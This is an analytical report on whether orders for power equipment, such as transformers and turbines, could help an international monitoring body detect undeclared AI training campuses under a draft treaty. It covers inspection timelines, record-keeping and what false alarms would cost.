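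Orders would also help with chips that nobody can trace. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, Epoch AI could link 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owns them. Further work could probably trace many of the rest, but on the order of a million would remain unaccounted for, enough for three 500 MW campuses. If their owner wanted to use them together on a new campus, orders for power equipment might be the first sign of the project.

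Turbine orders can also help a monitoring body find clusters that generate their own power, since those sites have to buy turbines, engines or fuel cells. Parshall looks for hidden clusters in grid measurements and sets such sites aside.

Even a weak method can help to deter violations. Parshall uses a rule from the theory of inspections, under which a rational owner cheats only if the chance of getting caught is less than

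gain / (gain + penalty)

If the gain from cheating is three times the penalty, deterring it requires a 75% chance of catching the violator. Suppose chip tracking and intelligence work would catch 60% of violators, and order records would catch 40% of the rest. Together they would catch 76%, just enough to deter cheating. Order records alone would fall far short of the threshold.

Equipment orders would be least useful for monitoring a government that controls the manufacturers and the grid company. It could buy the transformers for a secret campus through a national grid program, and a foreign monitor would see neither the contract nor an unusual buyer.

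### How the two-year target applies

Parshall's two-year deadline for finding a secret training run is the length of the longest run worth starting. Epoch AI's formula for that length weighs the extra time an earlier start gives a run against the older chips, weaker methods and smaller budget it locks in. If these improve at a combined rate of g per year, a run of T years that has to finish by a fixed date achieves an amount of useful computing proportional to

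T × e^(−gT)

For a given finish date, a run achieves the most when its length T is 1/g, or about 740 days at the slower growth Parshall assumes under an agreement. A four-year run would achieve about 25% less than a two-year run that finished on the same day. The same growth rates determine how quickly a finished run loses its value, so Parshall uses T as the deadline for discovery.

Equipment orders and the site itself would both reveal the campus well before this deadline. An observer who learned of the transformer order would know about the campus 2.7 years before it opened, and so 4.7 years before a two-year limit on the first run expired. An observer who relied on the site would know 1.8 years before the opening, and so 3.8 years before the limit expired.

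The target is far too generous for a large campus, however. Parshall calculates that about 20,000 H100s could perform 10²⁷ operations in 740 days. The 500 MW campus has room for 288,000 chips, which could do the same in about 51 days even if they were no faster than H100s. The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations, which the campus could reach in just over an hour. A monitoring body would therefore have to finish its work before the campus opened.

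The pace of AI progress also affects whether a violator needs equipment with long lead times. At today's growth rates, T is only about 4.5 months. To perform 10²⁷ operations in that time, a secret cluster would need about 107,000 H100s and 170 MW, so it would probably need a large transformer or its own power plant. If an agreement slowed progress, the owner could spread the same computation over two years and use only 32 MW. A cluster that size might fit behind the meter at one of the roughly fifty American industrial sites that Parshall considers large enough to hide it. Slower progress would give monitors more time, but it would also let violators use clusters that monitors would probably not detect from equipment orders.

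### From an odd order to an inspection

Suppose an unfamiliar company orders five 150 MVA transformers in January 2028, and the monitoring body learns of the order three months later. The company has declared no AI cluster, and no utility seems to be planning a substation that would use them.

The simplest response is to ask what the transformers are for. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, one government asks another, which must acknowledge the question within 36 hours and answer it within five days. The Chemical Weapons Convention, on which they modeled the procedure, allows ten days. Many buyers could quickly name a site and a customer, but a developer that bought early to attract a tenant might honestly be unable to name either.

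But asking the question would also reveal what the monitoring body can see. Harack and colleagues warn of this kind of leak when governments compare data about the grid. An owner who learned in April 2028 that someone had noticed the transformers would have almost three years to change suppliers or switch to smaller generators. The body might therefore want to check other records before it asks.

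The monitoring body could well start with utilities' grid plans, where a new 500 MW connection should appear. An off-grid plant would need a gas supply and perhaps a permit. Chip records would become useful later, probably in 2030, when the body could look for a large chip shipment to a buyer with no declared site for it.

The body could also track the transformers. Wasil and colleagues describe the US State Department's Blue Lantern program, which checks arms exports before licensing, before shipment and after delivery. Similarly, the transformer factory could report the delivery address, and an inspector could later confirm that the units were there. A transformer that weighs 100 tons or more is hard to divert secretly.

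Meanwhile, analysts could watch candidate sites by satellite. The transformers' voltage would narrow the search to land near 345 kV lines, or where one could be built. Nothing would be visible until work began in January 2029. But an analyst who knew about the order would be much more likely to recognize the cleared land as the start of a 500 MW project than one who had no reason to expect it.

If suspicion remained, a government could request a challenge inspection. Under the draft, the host country must grant access within 24 hours of the decision to inspect, and officials may search vehicles leaving the site in the meantime. Inspectors would immediately recognize a finished data center, but in early 2029 they might find only foundations. Baker and colleagues mention a method that suits this stage. The International Atomic Energy Agency checks nuclear facilities against their declared designs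 during construction to make sure they have no hidden rooms.

| Date | Event | What the body can do |
|---|---|---|
| April 2028 | It learns of the order | Check grid plans and permits, then ask about the purpose |
| Mid-March 2029 | The site work becomes noticeable | Match the site to the order and check the building's design |
| June 2030 | The transformers arrive | Confirm where they went and look for chip shipments |
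| Late 2030 | Crews install racks and cooling | Inspect the site |
| January 2031 | The campus opens | Respond to a run that could finish within weeks |

The draft treaty allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country. At that rate, inspecting the 244 suspicious orders in the base-rate example would take about 12 years if all the sites were in one country. A council whose first members are the United States and China must also approve each inspection by consensus. As written, this rule seems to let either government block an inspection on its own territory.

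Getting an answer to a query and access to a site would take about six days in total, plus the time the council needed to decide. The body therefore needs the extra 11 months of warning from the order to wait for better evidence and prepare a response, not to complete these formal steps. One possible response is to stop delivery of the transformers, which requires knowing about the order.

If the seller's government canceled the sale in mid-2028, the owner could order small turbines, wait 18 to 24 months for them and still open on time. If the government waited until the transformers were ready to ship in June 2030, switching to small turbines would delay the opening by one to two years. A late cancellation would cause that delay only if the owner had not already ordered other generators as a precaution.

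### The records it would need

The monitoring body would need records of orders, deliveries and holdings. An order record should give the buyer and its parent company, the equipment's ratings and voltages, the promised delivery date and the destination, if the buyer has chosen one. It should also show whether the purchase is a slot reservation or a firm order, and keep the same reference number when a reservation becomes a firm order, so that the body doesn't count the purchase twice.

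Delivery records would show where each unit went and whether it later moved. Owners would also have to declare the equipment they hold in storage, because estimates based on purchases and installations are very rough. Inspectors could check a sample of storage yards against these declarations. The list of holdings would need to include existing sites with large power connections.

A minimum size for reporting would keep the number of records manageable, but a violator could stay below it by buying many small generators. The body could reduce this problem by adding up each buyer's orders, though only if it knew which companies had the same owner.

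Manufacturers would be reluctant to share their order books, which reveal prices and customers' plans. For chip sales, Scher and colleagues suggest that international inspectors could check limited samples instead of complete records. This could also work for transformers if national authorities held the full list of orders. Their draft also protects whistleblowers who work for suppliers, so an employee who noticed a suspicious order could report it even if the manufacturer did not.

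### What a false alarm costs

A mistaken query does an honest buyer little harm beyond the staff time needed to answer it, provided that the answer stays confidential. If it leaks, landowners may raise their prices and competitors may learn where the company plans to build. A mistaken inspection exposes more commercial or military secrets and uses up one of the country's 20 inspections for the year.

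Mistakes become much more expensive once the body starts to delay projects. Baker and colleagues describe a range of responses to ambiguous evidence, from requests for clarification to a precautionary pause, in which the owner switches off some or all of its clusters during the investigation. At the earlier estimate of $6 billion for a year's lost computing, a pause at the 500 MW campus would cost about $500 million a month. Holding back the transformers could cost as much if it delayed the opening. In 2028, by contrast, the body could investigate for months without delaying anything, because the transformers would still be in the manufacturer's queue.

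The most dangerous false alarm would be one that led to an attack. The draft by Scher and colleagues lets countries sabotage or bomb facilities as a last resort if they have credible evidence that someone is developing superintelligent AI or is about to start. A transformer order falls far short of that standard because it does not even show that the buyer has any AI chips.
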